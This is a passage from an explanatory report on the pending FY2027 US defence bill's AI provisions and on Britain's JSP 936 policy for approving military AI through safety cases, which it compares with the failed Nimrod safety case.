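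None of this was law in early December 2026. The House committee approved its bill 44 to 12 in June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The full House passed its bill in July by only 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed on 14 July despite a 50–46 majority, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, not its AI provisions.

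Any of the AI provisions in the 2027 defense bill could still change or disappear, as parts of the previous year's test pathway did. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two versions, the full House's and the Senate committee's. By 4 December, leaders of the two chambers were close to releasing a compromise, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The compromise may also include the Banks-Gillibrand proposal. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks discussing a reporting duty for AI contractors as part of the defense bill.

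### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence already has a general rule for military AI, JSP 936 on "dependable" AI, published in November 2024. The rule covers every kind of AI from the first plan to withdrawal from service, so it does not exclude generative models as DOT&E's AI manual does.

Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee whether its AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. The riskiest proposals go up to the ministry's leaders or to ministers for approval. Project teams must assess the ethical risks and gather evidence that the system is safe, lawful and reliable enough for its intended use. British practice is to present the safety evidence as a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe for a given job in a given setting.

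A safety case suits AI partly because it has to cover the conditions in which the system will be used. A team that wants to use the Army's drone software in snow has to argue that it works in snow, and an approver can ask to see the trials. JSP 936 does not set a general failure rate, so approvers still have to judge how much evidence is enough. Most of them also belong to organisations that want the system, whereas DOT&E is outside the American armed services. JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry can amend it without asking Parliament.

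No published audit shows whether teams follow JSP 936 or whether it has kept an unreliable system out of service. It may have led teams to improve or drop some projects, but there is no public count of the proposals approvers have rejected.

The history of British safety cases gives some reason for caution. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the ministry with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people working on it missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, and most of them assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

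The approvers had the right kind of document and an independent adviser, but nobody had examined the evidence closely enough. An AI supplier with a popular product could benefit from the same assumption, especially if thousands of staff already use its model for office work. After the review, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that can restrict or stop military flying. JSP 936 did not create an equivalent regulator for AI.
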